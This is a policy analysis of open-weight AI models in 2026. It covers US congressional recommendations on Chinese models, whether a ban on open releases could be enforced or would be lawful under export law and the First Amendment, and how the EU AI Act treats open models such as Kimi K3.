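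Token share is also a poor measure of revenue. If 60 of every 100 tokens go to models charging $1 per million and the other 40 go to models charging $30, the cheaper models bring in about 5% of the revenue. Developers often use Chinese models for large batches of routine work and for AI agents that run in long loops, which consume tokens quickly. American companies could therefore still be buying most of their difficult work from closed models even if Chinese models have a 60% share of tokens.

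The price difference in this example is the largest the committees found. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers use both through an API. Uren notes that the committees did not evaluate the cost of running open models privately. A company that runs a model itself has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and may pay more than it would for an API if it uses the model only occasionally.

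Even between two APIs, comparing price per token can be misleading, because one model may need more tokens or attempts to finish the same job. In AISI's simulated attack, for example, an attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost less than twice as much as one with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about one-seventieth as much as the Claude model but did not get as far. The size of the saving depends heavily on the task and on how good the answer has to be.

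Free access to open-weight models may be temporary. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. FTC staff warned in 2023 about companies that start open to attract customers and close later.

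### What the committees recommended

The chairmen compared Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that Chinese models would be worse, since people can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

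The comparison with radio equipment applies better to tracing models than to replacing them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. Replacing an embedded model is expensive for the affected product, but it is a much smaller job than replacing radio equipment across the country.

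The committees' security evidence mixes two problems: a Chinese model might harm the company using it, and criminals might use the model to attack somebody else. On the first, independent researchers found, for example, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. On the second, the committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Keeping Chinese models out of American companies would address only the first problem. Uren found the committees' account of the risks to users "a bit handwavy" and pointed out that DoorDash already treated the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

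The 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models. It would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Federal agencies would create demand by buying the resulting models. The committees also want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

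They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could not be spent on them. These are targeted restrictions on who may use certain models. Airbnb could presumably keep its support assistant, and American developers could keep publishing weights. Even two committee chairmen who regard Chinese open models as a serious threat therefore wanted more American open models.

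### Whether openness spreads a rival's models

Open models seem so far to have helped China more than the United States, although the Action Plan assumed they would carry American influence abroad. The top American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving away the weights, selling related products and benefiting from the resulting dependence.

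Open American models also helped Chinese developers get started. Many first built on Meta's open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A ban on open American releases in 2023 might therefore have slowed them down, though the size of the effect is unknown.

In late 2026 such a ban would achieve much less. Chinese developers' own open models are already better than most of the American ones they could copy. American agencies have also assessed that six leading Chinese developers ran large distillation campaigns against closed American models, so keeping weights private has not kept all the capabilities in the United States. A ban would also remove American open models and leave foreign buyers with Chinese ones. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, likewise told Rogin and Frankel that closed models alone would not be enough for the United States to lead.

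This objection considerably weakens the claim of geostrategic value, because permission to publish does not make American models good or cheap enough for anyone to adopt. But it is a poor argument for banning American releases. It could support limits on the use of Chinese models, but those limits would reduce the savings and competition that justified openness.

### Who profits from each position

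Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open models from any developer, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). The July 2026 industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) also defends distillation as a normal way to improve a model, a position that benefits companies trying to catch up with closed competitors.

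Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. The House committees' proposal to let American developers train on the outputs of leading models would require some of these companies to help their competitors, and Uren expects furious lobbying from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, but a commercial motive could also explain the decision, since its new owner, SpaceX, sells the rival Grok models.

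A company's position on open models can change with its commercial situation. Baidu's chief executive argued for closed models until competition from successful open ones led the company to release its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Both sets of arguments may still be right, but such changes are a good reason to prefer evidence from people who do not sell models or chips.

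The economic argument has support from organizations with no open models to promote. Airbnb and DoorDash are buyers, so they benefit from open weights only if the models are useful to them, and the FTC had no product to sell. The claim that open release brings a country lasting influence has much weaker support, because it depends on predicting what foreign users will do once a better or cheaper model appears. DoorDash's answer suggests that many of them could switch.

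## Whether a ban could be enforced and would be lawful

A government that rejected all of these economic arguments would still need a ban that worked and that its courts would uphold. Suppose the United States made it illegal to publish, host or run any open-weight model above a certain size without a licence. Officials could probably enforce this against a large American developer before it released a model. Enforcement would get steadily harder after the release, and would be hardest against the people officials most wanted to stop.

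### From the developer to the private downloader

Developers are the easiest to control. Only a few companies can train an advanced model, officials know who they are, and the weights stay on the company's own machines until it publishes them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes the legal case for requiring government approval at this stage, much as US regulators certify an aircraft design before a manufacturer produces copies of it. A company with offices, staff and investors would very likely comply. Approval would not prevent theft, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, writes in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

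After a model is released, the obvious target for enforcement is the site that hosts it. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, so an order to that one American company would remove the most convenient source of a banned model. People who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on the site were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old, which suggests that people download new models quickly. Sites in other countries could also continue to offer the same files.

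The hosting site would also struggle to recognise what it had to remove. It can check whether an uploaded file is identical to a banned one, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so the altered file no longer matches. According to a July 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If the government banned Qwen, somebody would have to decide how much a start-up must change a Qwen model before it counts as a different one.

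Cloud providers matter because most people who want to run a very large model have to rent the machines. A provider that openly sells access to a banned model is easy to find and stop, but a customer who rents bare machines and loads the model privately is much harder to stop, because the provider normally knows how many chips the customer is using but not what is running on them. The provider would have to inspect the customer's files or memory to find out, and a hospital or bank would object to that. Governments can instead require providers to check who their customers are. In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security told providers to treat certain foreign customers' requests for help in training a controlled model as a warning sign. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still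 work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Large businesses would mostly obey a ban because they have lawyers, auditors and customers who ask questions, and could lose government contracts. But a company may not know that a product it bought contains a banned model. Cursor's customers, for example, did not know that its product used a Moonshot model. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on local servers, to a version improved by a US start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A statute could settle each case, but only by catching more harmless users or leaving a way round the ban.

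Start-ups would bear much of the burden of a ban. According to the Atlantic Council, a letter of 22 July 2026 from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network. Nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models to power their products. They were not a random sample of American businesses, but a ban would reach companies like theirs first because they operate openly.

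A ban would be almost impossible to enforce against private downloaders. Someone who has already saved a model can run it on a computer with no internet connection. The National Security Policy Center (2025), a research centre at the University of Virginia, considers it nearly impossible to show how someone will eventually use code or model weights, and many export rules depend on showing this. If police found a banned model on a suspect's computer after a crime, the suspect could face an additional charge. That could deter some people, but a person planning a serious attack already faces far worse penalties.

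### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

The size of a model changes this picture a good deal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). To estimate the memory it needs, multiply the number of weights by the space each one takes:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers often store each weight in two bytes. Users can round the weights to one byte or half a byte, which saves memory but usually makes the answers somewhat worse. The table compares Kimi K3 with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, based on data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

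| Space per weight | Kimi K3 | Chips needed for Kimi K3 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 16 gigabytes |
| One byte | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 8 gigabytes |
| Half a byte | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 4 gigabytes |

These figures cover only the weights, and a working system needs more memory to keep track of each conversation. Even so, the smaller model fits on an ordinary laptop, while Kimi K3 needs at least 18 specialised chips, and very few individuals own that many. Someone with fewer chips can keep most of the weights on a disk and load them in pieces, but the model then runs too slowly for most purposes.

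Kimi K3 is far easier to store than to run. The most compressed version would fit on one external hard drive, and a person could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in a little over three hours. A ban would therefore leave plenty of copies in existence, though most of their owners could not use them without renting chips in a data centre. If each chip cost $3 an hour, 18 would cost $54 an hour. A criminal gang could afford that, but a provider that checks its customers might stop the gang from renting the chips.

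A ban is most likely to work against the largest models, which also worry governments most. Enforcement gets harder as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. Once a model with Kimi K3's hacking skills can run on a single chip, cloud providers will no longer be able to stop people from using it.

### Releases from other countries

An American ban on publication would bind American developers, but the strongest open models come from China. In June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, according to Lawfare, an online journal of national security law. Foreign customers who lost one supplier therefore had another within a day, although neither model matched Anthropic's best. Both models must have been in preparation for some time, so the order did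 not cause the releases.

The United States has some power over foreign developers through its export rules, which can cover goods made abroad with American technology. In January 2025, BIS extended these rules to certain AI model weights produced in foreign facilities that depended on controlled chips, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company that trained a closed model on American chips could in theory need an American licence to send it to a third country. Making the company apply for one would probably take sanctions or the threat of losing more chips.

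The government could instead forbid Americans to use foreign models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) argues against an outright ban because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for cyber defence. A ban would also do little to stop attackers abroad from using the same models against American targets.

An agreement between the main countries that produce open models would avoid much of this problem. Without one, each government can reasonably argue that its own ban would lose its companies business and leave the danger largely in place. That argument is strong when equivalent foreign models already exist, but weaker when a country's own developer is about to publish a model that nobody else has.

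### Published information and the diffusion rule

US export law poses a further obstacle. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, generally do not cover technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that a company may need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but may not need one to post its weights for the whole world.

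The exclusion of published files from licensing makes more sense as a rule about what officials can control and what scientists may discuss than as a way to keep a capability from an adversary, for which it seems backwards. Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can already download protects nothing, and researchers would find it hard to work if they needed permission to share results with foreign colleagues. However, the regulations still cover certain published files that a machine can use to make a gun, so the government could try to write a similar exception for certain weights.

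BIS chose not to do this in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its diffusion rule, best known for limiting exports of advanced chips, also created the first US export controls written specifically for model weights. They applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS used computing as a stand-in for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Exporting the weights to any destination required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and certain allies.

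BIS required no licence for open-weight models of any size. It called this consistent with its general practice and cited NTIA's 2024 review. In a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS also judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh" the risks. NTIA had been unable to determine which were greater. The word "currently" allowed BIS to change its position later, but BIS gave no threshold for doing so.

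The rule also tied the control on closed models to the progress of open ones. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that a closed model weaker than the most advanced open-weight model was exempt even if its training had passed the 10^26 mark. For example, a company that had trained a closed model with twice that much computing would need a licence to export the weights in March, but not in April if somebody published a better open model in between. Developers had to make the comparison themselves or ask BIS to classify their model.

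This exemption put NTIA's third condition for marginal risk into law, on the reasoning that guarding weights achieves little when anyone can download better ones. It also meant that a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company, could have freed most closed American models from the licence requirement by publishing the weights of a better one. Had the rule been in force in July 2026, Kimi K3 might have freed all but the strongest.

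The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement itself counted as a rule and that the administration should have submitted it to Congress. As of July 2026, BIS had not published the promised notice and the diffusion rule was still in the federal regulations, according to the Mondaq analysis, although people often describe it as repealed. BIS could therefore have started enforcing it again without a new rulemaking, though open weights would still have been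 exempt.

### An export order for a hosted model

In the diffusion rule, BIS had controlled the weights of closed models but said it was adding no restrictions on using them through apps and APIs. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic did nearly the opposite. It required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although the weights stayed with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The department acted by unpublished letter, and according to Mondaq nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies normally publish their rules.

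Model weights are much more valuable to an adversary than access to a hosted model, because the adversary could alter them or, as Just Security points out, study them to develop a competing system. This means the government restricted the less valuable form of access, to American closed models, while leaving the weights of open models unrestricted.

Anthropic could comply with the letter because it controlled the servers, though it had to shut out everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The same letter sent to an open-weight developer after release would have achieved almost nothing. Sent before release, it might have had some effect, because the weights would not yet have been published and export law would arguably still have covered them. Whether BIS could use such a letter to prevent publication altogether is an open legal question, and a developer who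 fought it would probably rely on the constitutional right to free speech.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Whether it protects the publication of model weights depends largely on how courts read a few 1990s cases about encryption. The government then treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a licence to export it.

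Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department refused to allow either. Bernstein sued and won in a district court, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew its opinion, which therefore has no legal force, though other courts have cited it widely. The case ended without another ruling from the Ninth Circuit.

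In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program that broke DVD copy protection was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it. So even if a court finds that code is speech, the government may still be able to restrict it.

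Supporters of open weights also argue that publishing a model is part of scientific communication. Researchers share weights so that others can check, study and extend their work, and an article describing a model is a poor substitute for the model itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, told NTIA that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. In a joint comment it led with Mozilla, CDT also warned that export controls on weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. People also use language models to write, so restricting the models could burden their speech. One Lawfare article argues that rules aimed at language models should have to pass the most demanding constitutional test.

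The opposing view is that weights are functional objects. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. People exchange weights mainly so that a computer can run the model. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Otherwise, the First Amendment would cover every object that someone could learn about by examining it.

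Mark and Scher agree, and compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They overstate the precedent when they write that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected, because the court declined to rule on object code, as Rozenshtein explains. The comparison is still sensible, but no appeals court has settled the matter in their favor.

Rozenshtein concedes two exceptions. Someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation, and that act would itself carry a message. Users may also have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if nobody can read its object code. Rozenshtein responds to the second point that most people use models through a company's service and do not need the weights. That response was more convincing in 2024 than after the June 2026 order, which also cut off American customers' access.

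The functional argument seems stronger for most releases, because most people who download weights want to use the model rather than study it. It is less convincing when a research group publishes a model so that others can examine it. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, may also weaken the claim that nobody can understand weights. But a court that followed *Corley* might not need to settle these questions, since it could accept that weights are partly speech and still uphold a well-designed restriction.

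### What a licensing scheme would need

A licence for publication is a form of prior restraint, meaning that the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections anyway. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have looked for in licensing schemes:

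- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- a chance for the applicant to challenge a refusal in court;
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal.

The last of these safeguards would matter most for AI. Many licensing proposals would make the developer prove that a model is safe, but a court that applied this safeguard could instead make the government show that the model is dangerous. That would restore NTIA's default of allowing release unless there is significant evidence of risk. Deciding promptly would also be difficult, because an agency has to run serious tests before it can justify a refusal.

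A court would also ask whether the rule was well matched to its purpose. If the rule targets particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is called strict scrutiny, and few rules survive it. If the rule is neutral about content, it faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher think either standard might apply to safety tests and advise lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny.

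Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic that a careful scheme would survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that those organisations were about to attack. Mark and Scher infer that courts may accept restrictions based on risks that have not yet materialised. The analogy is rather loose, since that law covered help given to named groups, while a developer who publishes weights offers them to everybody.

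Cases about software better support the view that a ban could be lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a broad free-speech challenge to the US law against tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Judge Pillard's opinion in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* dismissed the arguments that the law was overbroad and a prior restraint, though the plaintiffs had dropped their claims about how it applied to them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is also weak, though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

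A blanket ban would be much harder to defend than a licence required only for models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in testing. If the purpose is to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons, a rule that also blocks harmless models restricts far more than it needs to. A size threshold would still miss small dangerous models.

The government would probably also need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval scheme for AI would require legislation, and worry that ordinary administrative procedure would be too slow.

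These constitutional problems only partly explain American caution. NTIA noted them but based its recommendation on other reasons. They also do not apply to governments outside the United States, most of which have also declined to impose a ban.

### When delay is worth its cost

An imperfect ban can still be useful. If a government keeps a dangerous model off the internet for four months, defenders have four more months to repair their software, even if somebody eventually publishes an equivalent. BIS argued similarly for its controls on closed weights, saying that a slower spread would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. Just Security accepts that export controls "may buy time", but doubts that they can succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world. Its concern is which country leads in AI, but a delay of a few months could help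 prevent harm even if it didn't affect which country leads.

The value of a temporary hold on a model's release depends on how people use the time and how soon a similar model appears elsewhere. Suppose a new model can break into a system that many hospitals use, and the hospitals need three months to replace it. If no comparable open model is likely for five months, a three-month hold gives them all the time they need. If a foreign developer publishes one after three weeks, they get less than a quarter of that time. If the hospitals lack the money or staff to replace the system, the hold only postpones the attacks. For a threat that could kill very large numbers of people, even postponement might justify a short hold, since the harm from waiting would be small by comparison.

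A hold does the least harm when it covers one model for a fixed period, because users still have the earlier open models and lose only the improvement. A permanent blanket ban does much more harm and would not necessarily provide a longer delay, since the next foreign release would end the benefit either way.

On this reasoning, the United States would currently gain little by holding back its own open models. The best of them trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about 12 weeks on Raschka's December figures, so an attacker could use the Chinese model instead. China is better placed to delay the spread of a new capability. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads China's proposed export controls as a signal that it could.

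## European law: exemptions that end where systemic risk begins

The European Union, unlike the United States, has binding rules for open-weight models. Under its AI Act, developers may publish weights without permission, and many open developers are exempt from some of the paperwork that closed ones have to complete. These exemptions do not apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Developers of these models have to meet all of the Act's duties for such models, regardless of the licence.

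### What the exemptions cover

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A model is the trained component, such as Kimi K3, and a system is a finished product built around one, such as a chatbot.

Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but the law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". It does not cover banned practices, high-risk systems or systems that interact directly with people. A free program that sorts holiday photographs is therefore exempt, but one that ranks job applicants is not, because employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields. The provider of a free chatbot must still ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine.

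The main duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, are in Article 53 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page). Paragraph 2 waives two of the four duties if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Article 54 exempts foreign developers, under similar conditions, from having to appoint a representative in the EU.

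| Duty | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Closed or restricted licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
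| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule.

### The reasons in the recitals

Legislators explained the exemptions in the Act's recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that come before its articles. According to Recital 102, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, open release can help research, innovation and economic growth, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information about use has already been highly transparent.

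Recital 103 limits the exemptions to components that are truly free. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103*, developers generally do not qualify if they charge for a component or make money from it through technical support or users' personal data.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, open developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what data they used or whether they respected copyright. The exemptions exclude models with systemic risk because, according to the same page, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse their developers from the Act's duties.

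This argument is more careful than a general claim that openness is good, because it supports excusing developers only from duties that publication partly fulfils. But the waived documentation would include how the developer tested the model and what it found, and the exemption doesn't require the developer to publish those results. Outsiders can run their own tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they need the staff and computing power.

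### The bargain of 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by how risky its uses were. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The two institutions disagreed about how strict the chapter should be.

In June 2023, Parliament voted for duties on all developers of foundation models, including those who published them under open-source licences. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. Hugging Face, GitHub and other organisations that depend on open-source work asked for lighter rules, since a volunteer project could not comply as easily as a large company.

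By autumn, negotiators were discussing two tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models altogether. In a joint paper that November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, under which developers would publish standard descriptions of their models and face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself, and that strict rules would hold back European companies. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had both lobbied against strict rules. Mistral published weights, so the French position also protected open release, but the joint paper was about foundation models in general.

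Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the two sides reached a deal on 8 December. It imposed transparency duties on all developers of general-purpose models, exempted open-source developers from some of them, and reserved the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The three governments also got a code, but as a way to show compliance with the law rather than a replacement for it. Probably no European model met the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations at the time. Industrial policy therefore seems to have shaped the exemption at least as much as the reasons in the recitals did.

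### Which licences count as open

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are fairly clear about which open-weight models count as open source. A model can qualify even if its training data is secret, but not if its licence is restrictive.

The European Commission lists four kinds of restriction that rule out the exemption:

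- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on passing the model on;
- extra conditions for companies with more than a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Meta's Llama licences fail on the third, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Developers may require credit, or require people who share altered versions to use similar terms. They may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. They can check users' identities, but cannot turn users away because of their country of origin.

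To decide whether a developer charges for a model, the Commission considers whether people can in practice use it without paying. A developer can sell optional support or premium versions alongside a free model. It loses the exemption if the model does not work without paid support, if businesses have to pay while academics do not, or if people can use the model only through the developer's own website and that site charges or shows advertisements. Requiring users' personal data counts as charging unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure.

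The guidelines give developers a modest incentive to choose more permissive licences, but a large company may prefer to write some documentation and keep the right to charge its biggest competitors. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

### Kimi K3 under the rules

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. To work out its duties, Moonshot would have to answer four questions.

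The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough minimum for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. K3 is far above that minimum, as the calculation below shows.

Uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU places it on the EU market, even if the model is free and another company runs the site. Moonshot is the responsible provider of Kimi K3 although it is based in China. Because K3 came out after 2 August 2025, it gets no transition period. Developers of older models, such as Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

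Kimi K3's licence almost certainly does not count as open source. Companies that sell access to language models and have annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. That requirement closely resembles two of the restrictions on the Commission's list.

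**Does it pose systemic risk?** Moonshot has not published K3's training compute, but there is a standard way to estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the weights. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, so it would pass 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, but *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives 15.5 trillion for the company's previous generation.

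| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as many tokens as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 at the threshold | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 10^25 |

Even if K3 was trained on no more data than K2, its estimated training compute would be only 3% below the threshold. The estimate leaves out later rounds of training and any computing used to generate training data, both of which recital 111 counts. K3 is therefore very probably above the threshold, though nobody outside Moonshot can confirm it.

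If so, Moonshot owes all the duties in the first table. It also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold. Moonshot could argue that K3 poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it would have to comply while the Commission considered this. It could not rely on K3's safeguards to make that case, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Even if K3 is below the threshold, its licence would still disqualify Moonshot from the open-source exemptions.

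Meta probably has much lighter duties for Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. It published the model in August 2026 under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A model that used all 30 billion weights for every token would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Unless Meta used a lot of extra computing to generate training data, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

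### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require safety measures or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A further regulation, which entered into force on 10 August, covers how developers must give the Commission access for testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

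The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, did not change this arrangement. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The site hosting the Commission's consolidated text marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Article 53. The amendments did give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, more power over some finished products built on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

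The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the office. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that questions on safety went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data went to about 20 companies.

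Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients. Virkkunen did not name the Chinese companies, which may well include developers of open-weight models. No fine or recall involving an open-weight model under the Act is publicly known.

Commission researchers are also testing Chinese open-weight models on their own secure machines, as is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report, adds that the Commission's research centre did not negotiate special access or licences with the Chinese developers. Published weights allow this kind of independent inspection. The tests are scientific work, not an investigation under the Act, but they could help officials decide which models to investigate.

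The Commission has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, who have to cover the leading American, Chinese and European developers. The AI Office relies partly on a voluntary code of practice to make supervision easier. Companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while others have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral signed the code and Meta did not. It also describes growing criticism of EU digital rules from the Trump administration, which could make officials more hesitant to penalise an American company.

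### Reporting incidents after the weights are public

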